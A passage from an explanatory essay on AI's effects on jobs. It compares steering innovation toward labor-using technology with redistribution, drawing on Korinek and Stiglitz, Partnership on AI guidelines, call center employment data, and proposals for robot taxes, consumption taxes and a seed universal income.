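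The Partnership also refuses to subtract benefits from harms, because they usually affect different people. It wants a separate plan for each risk, such as changing the product or compensating the people it hurts. Korinek's method instead adds up gains and losses across the economy. The Partnership's approach protects people whose losses a total would hide, but it can't rank products. For example, a tool that displaces 100 people and creates 10 jobs can have the same signals as one that displaces 100 and creates 200.

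One criticism of the 2021 method is that it considered only labor demand and wages. Klinova and Korinek admitted that replacing a million good jobs with 3.5 million degrading ones at the same pay would hardly benefit workers. They defended their focus by arguing that most people have little to sell but their labor and that workers in high demand can bargain for better conditions. The guidelines address the criticism by adding signals for breaks, schedules, autonomy, stress and other aspects of job quality.

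The Partnership's advice depends on the audience:

- It asks AI developers to assess products early and repeatedly together with affected workers, whom they should pay for their time. Workers should be able to stop a project if nobody can fix an unacceptable harm.
- It asks companies that use AI to stay neutral when employees organize a union and to share productivity gains with them.
- It suggests that policymakers build the assessment into regulation, or use it to decide which industries deserve tax breaks.
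- It suggests that unions use the signals to audit employers' systems and to draft contract terms.

Companies often want the things on the risk list, such as lower labor costs. The Partnership acknowledges this and replies that it is asking companies to seek profits responsibly, not to give them up. It also asks investors and governments to encourage such behavior. That answer is weak when a company's most profitable product is also its most harmful. The fast-food chain, for example, raises its profit by more than 40 percent, and no voluntary guideline would make it pay for jobs lost at its competitors.

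Early supporters mostly promised to try the guidelines. An Intel researcher looked forward to helping test them, an OpenAI policy employee wanted to help refine them, and the advocacy group United for Respect hoped to use them to evaluate employers. No completed assessment of a named product appears to be public. The US Department of Labor drew on the guidelines for its 2024 principles on AI and workers, according to the Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026). CECP, a business group, used the guidelines as a partial basis for a tool that measures how well a company listens to its employees when it adopts AI, a much narrower question than how the AI affects labor demand.

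In July 2026 the Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organizations to Washington to plan for a slow and a fast version of AI progress up to 2030. The Partnership intends to update the guidelines with the results, but the emphasis has shifted toward redistribution, which the 2023 guidelines left out. The Partnership's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) reports that the American discussions at the workshop favored taxes on AI wealth, more generous unemployment insurance and public services that don't depend on having a job. Participants in the global discussions supported impact assessments as a condition of government purchases, which is closer to the original program.

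### What happened to call centers

Chatbots have become far more capable since 2021, and there is now some evidence on the jobs they were expected to replace. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. Worldwide headcount had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall.

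In middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of call center workers who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar fields, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Klinova and Korinek had predicted that most displaced agents would not get the new technical jobs and would have to compete for others.

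But employment kept growing in the Philippines, which they had named as one of the main places where contact-center agents would lose work. Contact centers and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, the economist JC Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, believes that AI is driving the industry's growth, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026).

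The two sets of figures are compatible, because the global total can fall while companies move some of the remaining work to Manila. The Philippine figure also covers other outsourced office work and ends in 2025, while Revelio's data run into 2026.

Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Punongbayan points out that Philippine companies may have cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more people without AI. He also cites a study in which AI assistance let customer support agents resolve 15 percent more problems per hour. With the same number of problems to solve, a company would need 13 percent fewer agents. Philippine call centers could still grow by winning work from centers elsewhere, just as the fast-food chain kept its staff at its competitors' expense.

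The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline is Revelio's comparison with other office jobs in the same middle-income countries. Call center employment moved in line with those jobs until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while the other jobs kept growing. This makes a general slump an unlikely cause, but the decline could also have causes specific to call centers, such as proposed US restrictions on moving this work abroad. Punongbayan thinks these restrictions may lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines.

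Comparing companies that adopted chatbots early with similar companies that adopted them late would tell us more. But researchers would still have to track jobs lost at competitors and jobs created wherever customers spent the money they saved. They would also need wage data, because Korinek defines labor-saving innovation by its effect on wages rather than on the number of jobs.

### How much developers can predict

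Klinova and Korinek accept that indirect effects are very uncertain, especially when they spread through international trade, and suggest weighting each effect by how certain it is. They again draw a comparison with the climate, where scientists can't trace the precise effect of each company's energy use, but this doesn't excuse recklessness. In the Brookings paper, Korinek adds that a company that wants to avoid hurting workers should give possible losses more weight than possible gains.

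This reply works better for pollution than for jobs. A company that doesn't know how much damage its emissions do still knows that it should emit less, but a developer may not know whether a product will raise or lower demand for labor, so the cautious choice is unclear. A product's direct effects are much easier to predict than its overall effect. In 2021 it was fairly clear that chatbots would take over some of the agents' work, but much less clear that the Philippines would still be hiring four years later.

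General-purpose AI models make prediction harder still. The same model can replace a customer service agent, train a new agent, or write software for a shop that could never afford a programmer. Klinova and Korinek recognize that research with many possible uses has less certain effects, but offer no separate procedure for it. The Partnership on AI suggests that developers disclose risks once a system passes a threshold, for example \$1 million spent on computing and data for training. It also wants developers to require their customers to follow the guidelines.

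Every leading model easily passes that threshold, so an honest assessor would mark almost every signal as present. The company that buys access to the model can give much more useful answers because it knows which tasks the model will perform and who does them now, but it also saves money if the model replaces those people.

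## Is steering better than redistribution, and would it still help if AI could do most jobs?

Instead of steering, a government could let firms adopt whatever technology produces the most and then redistribute the proceeds. Korinek and Stiglitz would prefer this if redistribution cost nothing, so their case for steering depends on how much money is lost in transferring it from the winners to the losers.

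Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, argues for redistribution, using scenarios by Korinek, Chad Jones and other economists at Anthropic. In their extreme scenario, AI makes the economy 32.4 percent larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 percent. Workers as a group would earn almost exactly as much as they would have without AI, while capital income would be about 81 percent higher. Tabarrok extends the scenarios to ten years and finds that workers as a group would need compensation only in the modest one, where the economy grows least.

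These totals include large differences among workers, with people in cognitive occupations losing income and others gaining. Compensating those who lose would cost about 9 percent of GDP in the extreme scenario, and Korinek and his coauthors know of no precedent for compensation on that scale after a technological change. Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic because accountants will retire and young people will train as nurses instead. Governments can shift from labor taxes to consumption taxes, which capital owners also pay, and they have raised large sums quickly before, as when US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020.

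The tax shift would cover only part of the loss. Tabarrok calculates that moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP from labor to consumption would leave workers better off by 2.75 percent of GDP, and some of that would go to people whose pay had risen anyway. He also admits that retirement and career choice would do little by 2030. His argument is much stronger for a ten-year transition than a four-year one.

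### What transfers cost

In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz left the cases between free transfers and no transfers to later work. Korinek and Stiglitz take them up in the 2025 version. Each person $i$ pays a net tax $T^i$, which is negative for people who receive money, and the transfer uses up resources $\phi(T^i)$. The last dollar costs $\phi'(T^i)$, and the planner adopts more of a technology $A$ until

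$$F_A = \sum_i \phi'(T^i)\,\bigl(F_{\ell A}\cdot \ell^i\bigr).$$

The left side is the extra output from a little more of $A$, and the last bracket is again the change in person $i$'s earnings. If transfers cost nothing, the right side is zero and the planner makes the same choice as the market. Otherwise the planner stops earlier, where the extra output just covers the cost of compensating the losers.

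In the earlier automation example, the market automates 40 percent of tasks. At 30 percent, automating slightly more would cost workers about 61 cents for every dollar that owners gained. A government that loses 39 cents of each extra dollar it takes from owners would have just enough left to compensate the workers, so 30 percent is the best share. If it loses 10 cents, the best share is about 37.5 percent, and output is only 0.1 percent below its maximum. A country with an efficient tax and benefit system has little reason to steer, at least for the sake of incomes.

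Even where steering is worthwhile, it doesn't replace redistribution. But Stiglitz argues in *Pareto efficient taxation and expenditures* that policies that change what people earn in the market reduce the burden on taxes and transfers. When a worker earns a dollar, the government doesn't have to raise it from somebody else, and the worker doesn't need each new legislature to renew it.

Korinek worries most about whether large transfers are politically possible, but political opposition can also block steering. A tax that makes robots expensive hurts many of the same people as a tax on profits, so they have the same reasons to fight it. The political argument for steering is stronger for measures with less obvious losers, such as directing public research grants toward tools that raise demand for labor.

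### When labor loses its value

Korinek and Stiglitz find that as machines take over more work, steering becomes more valuable up to a threshold and less valuable beyond it. At first, workers grow poorer and need larger transfers, which cost more at the margin, so raising their wages directly helps more. But as wages fall, a technology that raises them by a given percentage adds fewer dollars, and this effect eventually outweighs the first.

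A simple example shows both effects. Suppose society wants every worker to have \$100, steering can raise wages by 1 percent, and each dollar of transfers makes the next dollar cost half a cent more.

| Wage | Transfer needed | Cost of the last dollar transferred | Wage gain from steering | Transfer costs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$90 | \$10 | 5 cents | 90 cents | 4.5 cents |
| \$50 | \$50 | 25 cents | 50 cents | 12.5 cents |
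| \$10 | \$90 | 45 cents | 10 cents | 4.5 cents |

In this example, steering is most valuable when the wage has fallen to \$50. Other assumptions would put the peak elsewhere, and Korinek and Stiglitz don't estimate where it lies in a real economy. With the numbers used earlier, the best robot tax for workers also rises and then falls as robots get cheaper. It is \$20 when a robot costs \$80, \$40 when it costs \$60, and \$20 again when it costs \$30.

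*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) supports the first half of the argument. In its model, AI makes some workers more productive and replaces others, and a tax on the first group can fully compensate the second. The necessary tax rate rises as AI improves. The model assumes that redistribution costs nothing, so the higher rate does no damage. If redistribution had the costs that Korinek and Stiglitz assume, the higher rate would make steering more attractive.

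The economic cost of transfers is less certain to keep rising. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that redistribution is costly today mainly because it discourages people from working, which matters less once human work produces little. The cost of redistribution could then fall just as people need more of it, and the best time to stop steering would come sooner.

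Much depends on what the government taxes instead. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) warn in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment. Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax, which owners of existing wealth pay when they spend it and which does not penalize saving.

### Work that people enjoy

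When wages no longer depend much on the choice of technology, Korinek and Stiglitz want innovators to aim at well-being more directly. In the 2021 draft, people care about how pleasant and meaningful their work is, as well as how much it pays. The larger the universal payment they receive, the more a planner should focus on those qualities of work.

For example, one technology might raise a worker's pay by \$1,000, while another makes the job more enjoyable. If the worker lives on \$20,000, the enjoyment might be worth as much to them as an \$800 raise, so the planner chooses the technology that raises pay. Now suppose everybody also receives a basic income of \$20,000. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, each dollar is worth half as much to this worker, so the same enjoyment is worth a raise of about \$1,600. The planner then chooses the technology that makes the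 job more enjoyable.

In the 2021 draft, firms ignore job quality completely, but only because the draft assumes that everyone works a fixed amount however bad the job is. Real workers quit unpleasant jobs or ask for more money to do them, which gives employers some reason to care about job quality. In part of the 2025 version, people choose how much to work. As the value of labor approaches zero, only those who enjoy their work keep doing it, without pay.

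Some evidence suggests that people would miss work even if they didn't need the money. Dynan and colleagues cite Ramamurti's survey of 12,000 Americans, in which 67 percent thought a future where robots do almost every job would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. They also cite an experiment by Hussam and colleagues in a refugee camp, where employment improved people's well-being more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. However, people in the camp may have had little else to do.

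A German study by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb suggests that some of the harm from joblessness comes from social expectations. Long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no job. The researchers think this is because society expects working-age people, but not retirees, to work. If so, losing a job may hurt less in a society where few people have one. That would weaken the case for preserving jobs in the distant future, but not while most people still work.

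Governments could also provide meaningful work without influencing technology. In Ramamurti's survey, 39 percent of respondents said that in a world with few human jobs they would prefer a guaranteed public job, and 31 percent a universal payment. Dynan and colleagues suggest public jobs caring for children and older people, since some of this work needs little training or equipment and many families can't afford enough care. Korinek and Juelfs are more cautious about tying income to work. Korinek and Lockwood report that the pair find it desirable only if work benefits people in ways that those people fail to take into account themselves.

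### Other reasons to tax automation

Whether a government should tax robots depends on what other taxes it can use. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that can tax every good and every kind of labor separately should not interfere with how firms produce. It could tax engineers and subsidize cleaners instead of taxing robots. Real income taxes rarely distinguish between occupations, so a robot tax may redistribute income between workers who gain from robots and workers who lose in ways that other taxes don't.

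The need for such a tax may be temporary. A 55-year-old welder can't easily become a nurse, but a 20-year-old can choose nursing from the start. Once the older welders have retired, the tax still lowers output but no longer protects workers who can't switch. But this assumes young people can tell which occupations will be safe, which becomes harder as AI spreads.

Workers' slow adjustment can justify slowing automation even for someone who doesn't care about equality. Displaced workers often can't borrow against their future earnings, so they cut their spending sharply while they retrain. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. Loans or better unemployment insurance would address the problem more directly, but where these are missing, a temporary tax on automation could help.

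Acemoglu also makes an efficiency case for redirecting innovation. In *Distorted Innovation*, he estimates that the market's misdirection of innovation causes large welfare losses in industrial automation, health care and energy. He attributes this misdirection to differences in markups (the gaps between prices and costs) and to effects on third parties that firms ignore. If he is right, redirecting innovation could make society better off even if transfers were free, whereas steering in Korinek and Stiglitz's main model could not.

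The two sides favor some of the same policies. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that the US tax code favors capital over employment, as Dynan and colleagues report, and Korinek also wants lower taxes on labor. Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent, according to Dynan and colleagues, but it would weaken the idea that workers earn their Social Security and Medicare benefits. The two sides differ more on how long to steer. Korinek expects the case for raising labor demand to fade as labor loses its value, but distortions from markups could persist even then.

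Economists also disagree about taxing AI itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, compared a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, to taxes on carbon and tobacco. He sees it as a way to discourage excessive adoption, according to Zhao (2026) in *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the AI Future*. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy AI services, at least until AI systems absorb much of the economy's resources. They argue that taxing AI as a business input before then would distort investment.

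### Competition from elsewhere

A country that discourages automation on its own may lose business to countries that don't. South Korea's experience shows that firms respond to such incentives. In 2018 the country cut the tax credit for large firms' investments in automation from 7 to 3 percent, and the affected industries installed fewer robots, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). ITIF warns that taxing robots could stifle innovation. But the number of robots isn't enough to tell whether Korean factories ended up with more jobs or fewer orders.

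Redistribution faces the same difficulty if governments fund it by taxing capital. Dynan and colleagues point out that, without international coordination, a higher tax on capital raises less revenue and harms growth more because investors can move their money abroad. A consumption tax avoids much of this problem, since it can apply equally to domestic and imported goods.

Some forms of steering also avoid this objection. Lower payroll taxes make a country's workers cheaper to hire, and a research grant for labor-using technology puts no domestic firm at a disadvantage. The objection is harder to answer when a single company holds back a labor-saving product, because its customers can switch to a rival that sells one.

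### Steering now and sharing later

Korinek recommends steering in the near term while governments build other sources of income, and in the INET article he describes it as a way to gain time. He wants to start a "seed" universal income, which would begin small and grow automatically as income from sources other than labor rises. Public stakes in AI companies could serve the same purpose. As machines produce more and labor loses its value, he would phase out work.

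Korinek gives no rate for the seed income. If, for example, average income is \$80,000, 40 percent of it comes from sources other than labor, and the government distributes 5 percent of that non-labor income, everyone receives \$1,600 a year. In the extreme scenario for 2030 that Tabarrok discusses, the payment would be about \$2,900. If average income quadrupled and labor's share fell to 10 percent, it would reach \$14,400. The payment would rise automatically, without a new law for each increase, but during a fast transition it would be far too small to replace a salary. Steering would have to support wages in the meantime, or governments would have to raise the rate.

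Korinek and Lockwood focus on the later part of this plan, studying how governments could raise revenue as labor income shrinks. They set aside the use of taxes to steer innovation, but their list of preparatory measures includes steering, alongside public investment funds and broad ownership of AI companies. In the next stage, consumption taxes would become the main source of revenue. If autonomous AI systems later absorb much of what the economy produces and people consume little of it, governments would have to tax those systems' capital. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate is about 4 percent a year.

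Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar sequence in June 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges \$200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reports that Amodei favors incentives to slow or reduce job displacement, and a universal basic income if demand for labor falls more permanently. His plan also includes wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, according to Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*.

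Steering may not gain workers much time. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the results were at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A research grant awarded when the best score was 2.5 percent might not have led to a usable product yet. But the index measures how well AI does remote freelance work, not how it affects wages, so it can't show how close the economy is to Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold.

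In July 2026, Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham published a statement urging people to prepare before AI's effects are certain. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including Acemoglu and 15 other Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI so that it complements people, according to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), but it does not commit the signers to any particular tax, subsidy or transfer.
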